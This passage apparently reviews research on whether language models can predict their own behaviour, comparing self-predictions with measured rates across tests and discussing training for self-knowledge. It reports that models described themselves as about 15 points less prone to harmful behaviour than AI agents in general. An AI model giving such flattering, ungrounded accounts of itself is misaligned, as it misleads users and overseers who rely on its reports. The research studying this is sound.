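On the moral dilemmas, a model's immediate choice often differs from the one it makes after reasoning. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict the choice it would make after reasoning, the prediction was much closer to that choice than its immediate choice was. The model could therefore predict the result of its reasoning to some extent without doing the reasoning.

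Another experiment suggests that a model might gain such knowledge by learning the behaviour itself, at least when the behaviour is producing a single word. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Although they never trained it to predict its own replies, it became better at predicting the first word of each one.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

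Users and developers want to know whether a system will lie under pressure, misuse a tool or favour one group of people over another, and seldom need to know the third word of its reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such tendencies, and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

Blandfort and Pawar divided each of nine existing tests of behaviour into many situations. One test, for example, measures how often a model drops a correct answer when someone objects, and each situation is an academic subject. The model then has to predict its rate in each situation. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

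The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller ones. Each answered the same questions about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". The last column of the table uses the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

| What the models received | Own answers about itself | Own answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
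|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When a model was given only a description, its statements about itself were almost useless. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to count as real. More tellingly, a model's own answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves.

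Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every model in the study. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the predicting model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. So the predictions were somewhat accurate about AI assistants in general but hardly reflected the differences between them.

On the test of factual knowledge, the models have almost no individual strengths and weaknesses. They all do badly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model. But on tests of whether an agent keeps to its instructions, that share is as high as 97%, so a lack of individual differences can't explain the models' poor self-knowledge there.

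The results don't rule out some self-knowledge. Predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour. That information might be about the model itself, or it might come from a way of reading the questions that the average didn't capture. The study found no advantage for frontier models but can't exclude a small one.

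Models described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. They gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and higher scores for factual knowledge. An answer such as "I would never do that" is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do, and slightly worse evidence than the same model's opinion of AI systems in general.

### How the two studies fit together

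Naphade and colleagues find privileged access when they ask a model about the word it is about to produce, while Blandfort and Pawar find almost none when they ask about a rate across hundreds of situations. The word depends on one computation, and a question about it sets off much the same computation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that because the rate summarizes many separate computations, the model cannot read it from any one of them.

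The comparisons also differ. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models give very different replies, so general knowledge of AI systems helps little. They compared a model's self-predictions with other models' predictions about it, but did not ask about AI agents in general as a control. Blandfort and Pawar show that this control matters because a model can score well on questions about itself just by knowing what AI agents usually do.

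In use, AI systems are asked questions about themselves more often than circular questions, and the evidence on how they answer them is discouraging. If a user asks whether the system will give in when she objects, a confident yes or no looks like a grounded answer but isn't based on facts.

### Training a model to know itself

An obvious remedy is to measure a model's behaviour and train it on the results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. The models learned to report the rates in their training data, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the reports partly described earlier versions of the models. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

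Training a model to correct its reports about itself may change the behavior it reports, just as a forecast can change what it forecasts, so each correction may need another. If training teaches a model to say that it drops correct answers 30% of the time, but the trained model drops them 20% of the time, the report is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar report the effects of a single round of training, so nobody knows yet whether the reports and the behavior would converge over several rounds.

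The improvement was also narrow. Training on overall rates made the models better at reporting rates from a description, but not at predicting them from the exact test questions. Training on single prompts helped only with single prompts. Neither taught a model about kinds of behaviour absent from its training data.

Once a system has told a user "I won't change my answer if you object", that sentence is part of the text it responds to when she objects, and it may hold firm because it said it would. If so, the question is no longer fully grounded, because the reply influences the behaviour it describes. A rate measured in conversations where the system made no such prediction corresponds to Heitzig's baseline, the probability when nobody gives a forecast. The experiments don't show how far a stated prediction moves the behaviour from that baseline.

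### Getting the test and the facts from outside the model

The grounded default needs a reliable test for groundedness and a source of facts about the system. Language models provide both poorly, so a developer would do better to get them elsewhere.

For the test, a language model could translate the statements into a formal list, and a short program could then run the propagation. Bae similarly suggests restating rules that refer to one another as constraints and passing them to a solver. This works well for finding solutions, but not for applying the grounded default. A circular system and its grounded version have the same solution, so a solver given only the constraints can't determine whether outside facts settled the answer. The program has to track which statement is about which.

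Most of the mistakes in these experiments came from models that had the full list of statements, and a program would prevent those mistakes. The translation would remain the weak point, because a program would not help if the model left a reference out of the list or failed to see that "any of your answers today" includes the current one.

The system could look up facts about itself in records of its measured behaviour. The records support answers about the situations they cover, such as "In tests on history questions, I dropped a correct answer in 12% of cases when someone objected." They help much less with new situations. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own results from other parts of a test, the correlation was only 0.19, and a different model that read the same results did better, at 0.28. The average behaviour of other models was a better guide than either, at 0.53. A system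 could report such an average as long as it says the figure describes other models.

If no record exists, the system should say that it doesn't know. That reply is often accurate for a question such as "Would you lie to protect a customer?", because the question has an answer that someone could find by running the test.
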